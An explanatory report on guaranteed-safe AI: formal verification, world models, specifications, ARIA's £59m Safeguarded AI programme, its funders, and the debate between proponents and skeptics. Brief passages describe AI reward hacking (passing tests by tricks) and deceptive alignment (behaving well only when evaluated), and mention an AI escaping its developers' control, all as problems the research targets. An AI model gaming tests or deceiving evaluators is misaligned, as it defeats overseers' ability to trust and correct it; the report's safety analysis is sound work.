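# Who funds provable and guaranteed-safe AI: philanthropy and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

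## What a safety guarantee for AI is and who funds the research

A safety guarantee for AI is a mathematical statement about what an AI system, or something it has produced, will not do, together with evidence that other people can check. The strongest evidence is a proof that a stated kind of harm cannot happen. More often, the evidence is an upper limit on the probability of that harm. Researchers who pursue such guarantees call their approach guaranteed safe AI. They draw on formal verification, a branch of computer science that engineers already use for aircraft controllers and computer chips. The name and the definition come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues.

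The largest known programme dedicated to this field is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs with £59m. Open Philanthropy, a leading private funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, has made few grants in the field.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking the proof, that a system meets a written specification. The specification states precisely which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable. For example, the specification for a program that sorts lists of numbers requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same numbers as the input. A proof that the program meets this specification covers every possible list, whereas testing shows only how the program behaves on the lists tested.

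Now suppose the engineer forgets the second clause. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets the shortened specification, and a correct proof will confirm that it does. Nora Ammann, who directs Safeguarded AI, wrote more generally in her letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that a proof can be no stronger than its specification and assumptions, and that getting those right for a real system remains hard.

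People write such proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean in which every step is written in a formal language. A small program within it, the kernel, checks the finished proof and accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. The rest of the software can be large and contain many bugs, because the kernel rejects any invalid step it produces. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write a checker in a few hundred lines of code. Someone relying on a proof therefore has to understand the checker and the specification, but doesn't have to read the proof.

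Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. At each step there are many possible moves, most of them useless, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Checking a proof only requires going through the finished sequence once. Factoring is similar. Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes a few seconds.

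Because of this difference, an engineer can leave the search to an untrusted AI system and check the result with a trusted program. David Dalrymple, who founded the ARIA programme, contrasted this with ordinary software testing in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). An AI system that learns to write code by passing tests can learn tricks that only pass the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. A kernel makes such tricks much harder because the system has to prove its code correct for all cases.

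A proof certificate is an object that shows a specification is met and is easier to check than to find. A written-out proof is one kind, and physical systems have others, such as Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of a system so that the number falls along every path the system can take, much as friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum. Having such a function shows that the system will settle down, without the need to simulate every path. For complicated systems nobody can write the function by hand, but researchers can train a neural network to serve as one and then check it with far less work than it took to find, as Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis that ARIA issued in May 2026.

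The method has worked on real machines. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which hired hackers mounted sustained attacks on systems that included a manned helicopter, and the formally verified components held up. One of those components was seL4, the small core of an operating system. Ammann adds that the effort needed for proofs has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. She supports the present programme largely because she thinks AI can reduce that effort.

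### World model, specification and verifier

A sorting program has a simple job because its specification mentions only its input and output. Whether software causes harm usually depends on things outside the program too. For example, whether a dose of medicine hurts a patient depends on the patient's body as well as the number the software printed. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore build a guarantee from three parts.

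The world model is a mathematical description of the environment in which the AI system acts. It must predict what would happen in the world as a result of a given output, and it must represent two sorts of uncertainty. Uncertainty is called Bayesian when the probabilities can be estimated from data, and Knightian when there is no sound basis for a probability, as may be the case with what a particular person will choose to do. For Knightian uncertainty, the model can list a set of possible behaviours, and the guarantee must then hold for every one of them.

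The specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, using the terms of the world model. Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Engineers routinely write specifications for narrow tasks, but nobody has a satisfactory one for a chatbot that should never give harmful advice, partly because people disagree about whether borderline cases count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set the acceptable level of risk, ideally through collective deliberation, rather than leaving it to the developer alone.

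The verifier takes the AI system, the world model and the specification, and returns a guarantee. The guarantee may be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or a reliable upper bound on the probability that it does not. If neither is possible, the definition also allows an estimate of such a bound that becomes more accurate as the verifier uses more computing time.

An appendix to the same paper gives the definition in symbols. A policy π is the rule the AI system uses to choose its next action from what it has seen and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a score ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. A system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result falls in a permissible range.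 If the score is the probability of an accident, for instance, that range might be 0 to 0.01.

The definition is broad, and "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Bottom of the scale | A middle level | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None; the assumptions sit unstated in the training data | Models of cause and effect, some perhaps machine-made, that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
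| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | A complete statement of everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated searches for inputs that make the system fail | A reliable bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The paper counts only levels 8 and above on the verifier's 0-to-10 scale as strong guarantees. Almost all the testing AI companies do today would fall well below that. The definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification. This condition attracts the most doubt, and the paper itself raises the objection that the world may be too complex for anyone to model well enough.

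### Networks, programs and controllers

The phrase "verified AI" can refer to three quite different objects, and the guarantees that go with them differ in reach.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of learned values, and a verifier can prove some of its properties directly. For example, it might prove that no small change to the pixels in an image of a stop sign will make the network label it as something else. That proof would not cover what happens in the street after the network labels the sign. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a large literature on such proofs. They note that the specifications typically concern the network's inputs and outputs, and that some of the methods work only for restricted classes of network.

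When an AI writes a program, the proof is about the code, so the network that wrote it can remain opaque. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a language model that translates software from C into Rust, a newer language that rules out many common memory errors. The specification requires the new program to behave as the old one did and to be free of specified kinds of security hole. The world model contains only the limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. In its latest call for proposals, on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA asks for this type of work, in which security-critical software has machine-checked proofs of its key properties under stated assumptions. The guarantee would still hold if a person had written the same code, but it does not cover anything else the AI does.

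Verifying a plan or controller that acts in the physical world requires all three parts in full. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a world model that includes other road users, the weather and the behaviour of the people on board, with a ranked rulebook as the specification. They add a monitor that checks during the journey whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system with a smaller set of core safety rules that takes over when they do not. ARIA's original plan also involved this kind of verification. In an earlier call for proposals, ARIA described a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The gatekeeper was meant to let an output through only if it came with a checked guarantee.

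### A worked example

Suppose engineers prove that, if the world model holds, a water tank's controller lets the tank overflow with probability at most one in a million in any given hour. Over 10,000 hours, or about fourteen months, the chance of at least one overflow is at most 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01, or 1%. Adding up the hourly limits is valid even if an overflow in one hour makes another more likely.

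The world model contains assumptions, for example that water never flows in faster than a certain rate, that the valve closes within five seconds of a signal, and that the level sensor is accurate to a centimetre. The proof is silent on what happens when one of these breaks. Say the engineers put the chance that at least one will break during the 10,000 hours at 2%. Harm can come about while the model holds or after it has failed, so

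P(harm) = P(harm given the model holds) × P(model holds) + P(harm given the model fails) × P(model fails).

No probability is greater than 1. Putting 1 in place of P(model holds) and of P(harm given the model fails) can only make the right-hand side larger, and it leaves a rule that is easy to use:

**P(harm) ≤ P(harm given the model holds) + P(model fails)**

For the tank, this gives 1% + 2% = 3%. This is the worst case, in which the tank always overflows if the model fails.

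Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar rule in a footnote. If a policy provably meets its specification whenever the model is right, and the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A 2% chance of model failure over 10,000 hours means ε is about two in a million per hour, so even a small hourly chance that the model is wrong is larger than the risk the engineers worked to bound.

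Making the proof a hundred times tighter would cut the first term from 1% to 0.01%, but the total would still be 2.01%. Halving the chance of model failure from 2% to 1% would bring the total to 2% with the original proof. That 2% chance of model failure has to be estimated from failure records for valves and sensors, tests and expert judgement, rather than proved. A guarantee about the physical world therefore still depends in part on the kind of evidence that its advocates consider insufficient alone. Such records exist for valves, but it is hard to see where a trustworthy figure would come from for a system that deals with the world economy.

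A monitor and a backup reduce the second term. If they prevent an overflow in nine out of ten cases of model failure, P(harm given the model fails) drops from 1 to 0.1, the second term falls to 0.2%, and the total is at most 1.2%. This is one reason Ammann's thesis proposes to certify the main controller, monitor and backup together. Operators can also limit a certificate to a short period and renew it only after fresh verification. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this because the proof then has to cover a shorter period.

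### The funders

The UK set up ARIA in 2022 as a taxpayer-funded agency modelled on DARPA. Amin and Wichers recount its history and criticise its awards to American companies in their investigation *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*. According to Ammann's thesis, an ARIA programme should pursue a capability that is unlikely to emerge without the agency's intervention. The £59m announced on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page is the commitment for the whole programme, not the amount awarded or paid out so far.

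Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Good Ventures has no staff of its own (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*), and the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving on their donations. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had supported AI safety since 2015 and had helped the couple give over $4bn. That total covers every cause, including malaria vaccines and farm animals, so it gives little indication of the size of the AI safety budget. Other donors contributed over $100m in 2024.

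The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Max Tegmark, one of its founders, co-wrote the definition of guaranteed safe AI. He and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued for provably safe systems in 2023.

Some donors fund AI that proves theorems, mainly to advance mathematics. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs and runs funds for wealthy donors, set up the AI for Math Fund with the trading firm XTX Markets. Better theorem provers and larger libraries of checked mathematics would also help anyone building a verifier.

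Whether money counts as AI safety funding depends on how broadly the term is defined. Direct funding pays for work on formal verification or quantitative guarantees with AI safety as the stated aim. For example, ARIA supports nine applications teams to develop mathematical and computational methods that give quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Adjacent funding pays for AI theorem proving, verified software, or organisations with a wider agenda that may also help guaranteed safety.

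The Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute is an example of adjacent funding, since it covers the whole problem of making advanced AI act as intended. It had £27m available for some 60 projects in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. In a UK Government press release, Ammann, then a technical specialist at ARIA, welcomed the chance to work with the project on mathematically rigorous assurances that would complement Safeguarded AI. Her remark makes some overlap likely, but it doesn't show how much of the £27m could be counted as direct funding.

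This report classifies individual grants rather than funders, since ARIA also backs the Alignment Project. Some awards are borderline. ARIA is giving £22m to eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. The immediate product is verified software, which on its own would make the funding adjacent, but the report counts it as direct because the awards belong to a programme whose declared purpose is the safe use of AI.

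## What proponents and skeptics argue about guaranteed safety

Researchers disagree about how much of the danger from AI a guarantee could cover, which partly determines how much money this work deserves. They have debated this mostly on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers post essays and answer each other's comments. In a post there, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann named the two critiques she considered most substantive: *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, and "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety", an essay that Andrew Dickson published in 2024. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users. He declined an offer to co-author "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", though he supports the research as one part of a diverse portfolio.

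### The limits of testing

Proponents of proof start from the limits of testing. Suppose a system passes n tests in a row, each drawn at random from the situations it will meet in use. If it fails each test with probability p, the chance of n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n passes give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing at that confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. Changing the system may mean starting again.

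The assurance that testing provides depends on the tests resembling real use. Dalrymple and colleagues give two reasons why they may not. Attackers deliberately search for rare inputs that cause harm, so it hardly matters how seldom those inputs turn up by chance. An AI system might also recognise when it is being evaluated and behave well only then, which researchers call deceptive alignment, and a system that did this perfectly would pass every test.

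In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks) is to build systems that provably meet requirements set by people, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, the design software would release nothing without a proof that it was safe for humans, and the DNA synthesis machine, the chips and the drones would not run without a proof either. In a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said the harm should be impossible according to the laws of physics.

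Omohundro also argues from logic that if a system really is safe, Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a proof of its safety exists, so designers may as well make that proof explicit. But the theorem guarantees a finite proof only for statements that are true in every structure satisfying a given set of axioms. A system might be safe because of a fact about the world that nobody has written down as an axiom, in which case the available axioms yield no proof. Even where a proof exists, it may be too long for anyone to find.

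Hatfield-Dodds accepts that developers need very high assurance before they release an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe. He wants them to combine experiments, tests and proofs to get it, since he regards safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly treats formal verification as one kind of evidence for a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other kinds include expert judgement. The paper also calls for evidence that the verified model corresponds to the system as built.

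Proponents are right that testing alone cannot rule out rare or hidden failures. Whether a proof can rule them out depends on what the proof is about.

### Models of the physical world

Dickson's main objection is that mathematical proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check part of the landing computer's design against every permitted input. They proved nothing about the landing itself, which a defective transistor could still have ruined. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from about 50% to about 40%.

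Biology is much harder. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its starting state. In 2024 Google scientists completed a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, which takes up 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds thought that a proof of safety for DNA synthesis would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

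But Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the setting require, not a complete simulation. Where feasible, they say, it should err on the side of caution by allowing for more than can really happen. For example, it is possible to put a limit on how fast a tank fills without tracking water molecules. In a reply to Dickson, Martinez Suñe added that Dickson's essay had misdescribed the aim, because the specification can itself contain probabilities and the approach seeks a quantified limit on risk, not a failure rate of zero. This correction is fair for "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", but Dickson's description better fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote of making harm provably impossible.

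An overly cautious world model can make a guarantee impractical, though. Suppose a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and its world model allows for any pedestrian to run in any direction at 3 metres per second. Someone standing 1.5 metres from the car's path could be in front of it half a second later. To be certain of stopping by then, the car can travel at no more than 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 metres per second, or 9 kilometres an hour. That guarantee is sound but useless on a city street, where cars pass people on the pavement at several times that speed. The modeller can allow a higher speed by assuming that people on the pavement rarely leap into the road, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption being right.

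The main disagreement is over whether anyone can build models that are cautious enough to be trustworthy but still permit useful work. A DNA synthesis machine limited to a list of approved sequences would be fairly easy to certify, but useless to anyone studying a new sequence. Hatfield-Dodds challenged proponents to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that would block dangerous outcomes without also blocking the biologist Kevin Esvelt's research. Human psychology is even harder to model. Ammann had suggested that the approach would suit AI systems able to exploit human psychology, and a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a cautious model of it. If the model allows any reaction to any sentence, a chatbot can be safe only if it says nothing.

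Omohundro replied to Dickson that every engineering discipline already has precise models of its domain. Engineers design bridges by following written rules, for example, and bridges seldom fall. If someone wrote those rules in Lean, an AI-designed bridge could come with a proof that it follows them. Another participant objected that the rules work because the people following them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that obeys every rule and still falls down. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and said that the proofs would have to cover every action that a specified class of attacker could take. So formalising existing engineering knowledge would catch honest mistakes, but guarding against a hostile AI would take models that engineers have rarely needed.

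Some doubts concern the physics that a safety proof would rely on. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's suggestion that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Omohundro thinks known physics already accounts for everything in ordinary experience, leaving aside places such as black holes and the early universe. He may well be right, but such a theory is a long way from a usable model. Another participant pointed out that someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not work out how it freezes under pressure.

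Proponents also plan to monitor systems while they run. A skeptic commenting on Ammann's reply called it "risible" to claim that anyone could produce cautious models tight enough to be useful. The commenter thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This overlooks that the guarantee depends on the model's assumptions, which can fail, as with the water tank. The monitor is there to catch such failures. But the skeptic has a point that "guaranteed" suggests something stronger than a conditional bound.

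Dickson also raised the practical problem of confirming that a proof about a machine describes the physical machine at hand, which could have a hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. He expects this to require intensive, continuous inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Omohundro proposes hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann lists the problem among the open challenges and hopes to adapt work on confidential computing and supply-chain security.

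Proponents have good replies when the system is a machine whose physical limits engineers know well, such as the valve on a tank. For biology, human psychology and society, they have described what a cautious model should do but have not produced a cautious model that would also be useful.

### Writing down what counts as harm

Even a perfect world model would not settle which outcomes to forbid. Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A rule against false statements would miss a genuine photograph that misleads people because it is shown out of context, and a rule against misleading statements would need a definition of "misleading" that nobody has.

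The problem is also hard inside computing. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, a supporter of verified code pointed out that a programmer can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. Proving that the program will never do something innocent-looking that triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet is far harder. The programmer would need a statement covering every system the program might touch, including undiscovered flaws.

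Software researchers face a smaller version of this difficulty whenever they ask an AI to write code. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) defines the task as automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. These can be ordinary tests, which check particular cases and work in any common programming language, or contracts, which state conditions that the code must satisfy. The strongest are complete specifications in a specialised language, from which a tool generates provably correct code. Stronger forms require more elaborate specifications and tools. Since a user's request is usually incomplete, Lahiri sees value in clarifying only the points where it is most likely to be ambiguous.

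*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines exactly what can go wrong. Let I be the set of behaviours the user intends, and F the set the formula admits.

- The formula is sound if F ⊆ I, meaning that everything it admits is intended.
- The formula is complete if I ⊆ F, meaning that it admits everything intended.

The careless sorting specification, which accepted the empty list, is complete but unsound. A correct formula has to be both sound and complete. Software cannot check for both properties automatically, because only the user knows what the set I contains.

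For safety, soundness matters more than completeness. An incomplete specification forbids some harmless behaviour, which makes the system less useful, but an unsound one permits harmful behaviour and so gives false assurance. Proponents can therefore accept an incomplete specification, much as they accept a cautious world model, but they still have to know that it is sound.

Their best answer is to focus human attention on the specification. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes the job that remains for people as deciding whether the statement is the right one. Ammann's programme pays for tools that would show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and help them express goals they have never put into words. Such tools could make mistakes rarer, but someone still has to recognise a mistake when they see it.

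*Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro, proposes projects to advance their approach. A reader with experience in cryptography replied that researchers in that field have spent decades on formal definitions of security and still publish proofs that turn out to be wrong or to rest on a wrong definition. The reader expected proofs about AI to be more error-prone, because researchers would not have decades to refine them.

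Omohundro replied that society could start by formalising things such as voting procedures and prediction markets, so that people could trust software to implement them correctly. The reader found this more feasible, but said it would do nothing about AI-created bioweapons and so was hardly an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro said these modest goals were a first stage on which more advanced protections would depend.

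Quinn Dougherty, who wrote a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, now holds a view close to the skeptics'. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, Dougherty (2025) limits the case for specifications mainly to pure functions, which are pieces of code that compute an output from their input alone and change nothing else. In areas such as human values, Dougherty expects a powerful optimiser to exploit any gaps in the specification. The objection therefore holds for harm in general, but it is much weaker for narrow software properties, which people can state in a few lines and inspect.

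### The size of neural networks

Hatfield-Dodds says that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that computers round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't describe the system that actually runs, and that rounding errors do cause real bugs.

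A simple calculation shows why size matters so much. One way to bound a network's outputs with little computation is to replace each number with an interval that certainly contains it, then carry the intervals through the network layer by layer. However, this method does not track how the numbers are related. Omohundro gives the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but the method treats the two x's as unrelated and returns the interval from −1 to 1.

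The error can multiply over many layers. Suppose a and b are each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes a + b and a − b, whose intervals run from −2 to 2. The second layer takes half the sum and half the difference of these results, which gives back a and b exactly. But the method does not track that both results depend on the same a and b, so its intervals still run from −2 to 2. Each pair of layers leaves the numbers unchanged and doubles the intervals. After 50 pairs, the method allows values as large as 2⁵⁰, about a million billion, although the true values are still between −1 and 1.

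In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, one participant expected simple intervals to give meaningless bounds for a model such as Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters. The participant accepted that methods that track the relations between numbers do better, but noted that tracking every relation takes time that grows exponentially.

Dougherty reached a similar conclusion from a different line of research. In the 2024 paper "Compact Proofs", Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs about toy versions of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The computation needed to check these proofs still grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width. At that rate, verifying a network a hundred times wider would take nearly a million times as much computation. Dougherty considers the paper approximately a negative result and calls direct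 verification of learned networks a "nonstarter".

The size of the largest network that anyone has verified is harder to establish. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* puts the limit at about one million neurons, in specialised cases and for modest properties such as local robustness, as in the stop-sign example. The document is unsigned and undated, so the number is at best a rough guide. It also counts neurons, whereas Hatfield-Dodds counts parameters, and a network usually has many more parameters than neurons. Verifying local robustness on a million neurons falls far short of showing that a chatbot will never help someone build a weapon.

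Proponents can answer that they do not need to verify the network. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that people could require even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Tegmark's 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, included a toy case of a network that had learned to add numbers from examples. A program extracted the network's method as Python code, and the researchers used Dafny, a language for verified software, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training examples.

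Two years later, Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, based his whole proposal on this idea. Developers would use their most powerful networks to discover new methods and write them out as verified code, but would stop deploying the networks themselves. He compared this to a scientist inventing a new way to steer a rocket, where we ask for the code and check it rather than put the scientist in the rocket. He conjectured that more intelligent networks will be able to express a larger share of what they know as code. If he is wrong, the method would leave out much of what makes powerful AI valuable.

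When a neural network must remain in control of a machine, proponents hope to keep the network small or rely on a trained certificate. Ammann considers these certificates promising for systems such as power grids, where an ordinary written proof may not be feasible.

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of AI that writes verified tools, but doubts that it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. He expects machine learning to outperform explicit software at the tasks it does best, so people will keep using neural networks for those tasks and will have to deal with the risks. He also thinks a tool can easily be turned into an agent. Someone can ask the tool which action would be best, have a robot carry it out, and repeat the process in a loop.

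The proponents' reply removes the size problem for any task whose result is a program or a plan with checkable effects. It helps much less with a network that talks to people, because its output is the conversation, and checking a conversation again raises the problem of specifying harm.

### Cost, competition and time

Verification has always been expensive, so a company that insists on it may lose to competitors that don't. Omohundro proposed that an AI should take no action in a dangerous setting without a proof. A participant in the same discussion predicted that this rule would be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if applied to every dangerous application, even after a massive effort to improve verification.

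Proponents expect AI to reduce the work that verification takes. In 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote that a software team might spend a year building a system to control an industrial process, and that within two years an AI might produce a verified version in an afternoon. Tegmark's 2025 talk reported that AI systems given finished code, which only had to prove that it met its specification, succeeded 96% of the time, up from 68% a year earlier. When they had to write both the code and the proof from a specification, they succeeded on 82% of problems in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. AI theorem proving has continued to improve, so these figures are probably low by now. They also come from a set of test problems, so the 82% success rate does not mean that AI could verify 82% of commercial software.

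Companies have begun to use such methods on real products. According to *Asking the Right Question*, Amazon Web Services uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for controlling who may access what. Tegmark's group is working on the messaging app Signal.

Dickson grants that AI will help with the proving, but says the hardest parts come earlier, in world modelling and specification. Experts have already put something like millions of hours into those problems, and he doubts that adding AI systems of human expert ability would solve them soon. Tegmark and Omohundro conceded part of this in their 2023 paper. They wrote that only an AI at the level of AGI might be able to turn all of its own knowledge into code, by which time, according to some researchers, it would be too late.

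One participant in the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post estimated that their programme would take at least five to ten years of effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI assistance. Omohundro replied that AI systems would do most of the work. The participant accepted this but still worried about putting the results into use, which would mean changing programmers' habits and replacing physical infrastructure. Omohundro suspected that such changes would not begin until AI had caused disasters. He and Goldhaber had imagined a hopeful scenario in which a specialised model appeared in 2025 and rapidly cleared the world's software of vulnerabilities. But in May 2026 Ammann wrote that the ability to verify software had still not kept pace with AI's ability to produce it.

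A law could remove the competitive disadvantage by placing the same burden on everyone. Tegmark proposed one in 2023 that would make AGI without quantitative safety bounds illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. This moves the difficulty from engineering to politics, and ARIA has since lost confidence that countries will soon agree on the kind of gatekeeper it first planned.

The two sides have also bet money on the question. Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects included a mechanical lock that provably could not be picked, which Hatfield-Dodds called "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". It is a good test case because a lock is small and made of well-understood parts, but the proof would still need a physical model, a definition of picking and a way to account for determined attackers. Another reader asked whether an electronic key with adjustable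 cuts and pressure sensors would count as a pick.

Omohundro declined to bet, saying he was arguing that the projects should happen, not predicting that they would. A co-author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", apparently Goldhaber, accepted and put up $1,000 against $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, there is no formally verified design for an unpickable lock, or if fewer than three working copies exist. If the lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it, with the design available in advance.

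At those odds the proponent breaks even with a 1 in 11 chance of winning, about 9%. In a later, undated comment the proponent reported that their estimate had fallen below 10%. They had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical hardware to start within six months, and none had. They did not concede, because they were unsure how much AI alone might speed things up. Nobody seems to have seriously tried to build the lock, so the bet is weak evidence that it is impossible and better evidence about the pace of the field, which had not started on a demonstration it had itself suggested.

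Some proponents have since narrowed their claims. Dougherty renamed the newsletter to focus on AI security, and now presents proofs as one layer of defence among several. A proof removes mismatches between a program and its specification, but it doesn't remove mismatches between the specification and the world, or side channels, which let an attacker exploit something the proof left out. Dougherty would use proofs to harden infrastructure such as power grids and SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote computers, so that an AI that had escaped its developers' control would find it harder to take anything over. Hatfield-Dodds would probably dispute little of this, since he already considers verification an important part of the portfolio.

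Omohundro has not moved as far. According to Dougherty, Omohundro said in an email that he would rather try to close the gap between specifications and the world than fully embrace layered defence.

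## How ARIA designed and budgeted Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI to answer three objections from skeptics: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that AI trained to meet such a specification could not compete economically, and that nobody would use it even if it could. In his programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI: Constructing Guaranteed Safety* (2024), he proposed that each part of the programme disprove one of these claims by building what the skeptics said was impossible.

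### How an ARIA programme works

An ARIA programme starts with a programme director, who chooses a research goal, publishes a thesis explaining it, revises the thesis after public comment and then issues calls for proposals. ARIA calls the people and teams it funds "Creators". According to ARIA, Dalrymple is a software engineer who had spent five years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy. He had previously worked at Twitter and co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin.

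Reviewers from inside and outside ARIA assess the proposals, and shortlisted applicants meet the director before the final decision. ARIA normally pays the whole cost of a project, and its *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Proposal Guidelines* (2024) made financial contributions from applicants optional. Most teams must do more than half of their work in the UK, but ARIA can make exceptions, and it funded theorists in Pisa and Tallinn.

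ARIA requires the capability a programme pursues to be unlikely to come about without ARIA, to promise very large social and economic returns, and to change people's view of what is possible or valuable. The last condition shaped Safeguarded AI. In its August 2024 call for applications teams, ARIA described verified software as highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper, but excluded it because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. ARIA planned a separate call that would accept verified software. It chose to take on the harder problem of physical systems, but has since turned to security-critical software.

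Under section 3 of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, ARIA "may give particular weight" to the potential benefits of research that "carries a high risk of failure". The section permits this without requiring it, and sets no limit on how much failure is acceptable. ARIA must also consider benefits for the UK, such as economic growth or a better quality of life. According to the act's explanatory notes, the government planned to invest £800m in the agency. The £59m for Safeguarded AI is about 7% of that.

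ARIA accepts a high risk that the whole idea behind Safeguarded AI will fail, but it does not promise to keep funding projects that are going badly. Dalrymple wrote that the programme would be valuable if any one of its three tracks succeeded. ARIA reviews the teams building the main software after 12 months, and it said in its February 2025 call that it would close projects with no viable way forward. Theorists could expect to change direction every quarter or even every month.

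### From world model to checked controller

One example in the thesis is an electricity grid. The operator has to keep supply equal to demand at every moment and would like an AI system to do this without risking a blackout.

In Dalrymple's plan, engineers first build a world model of the grid with AI assistants. The assistants extract equations from scientific papers and measurements from spreadsheets, then propose additions to the model. People review every addition in a version-control system, like those programmers use to track changes to code. Dalrymple wanted to limit these assistants to roughly human ability.

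The people whom the system will affect then decide together what risk they will accept. They might choose a specification like this one, which puts an example from the thesis into words:

**P(someone is harmed with the AI in control who would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1 in 10,000**

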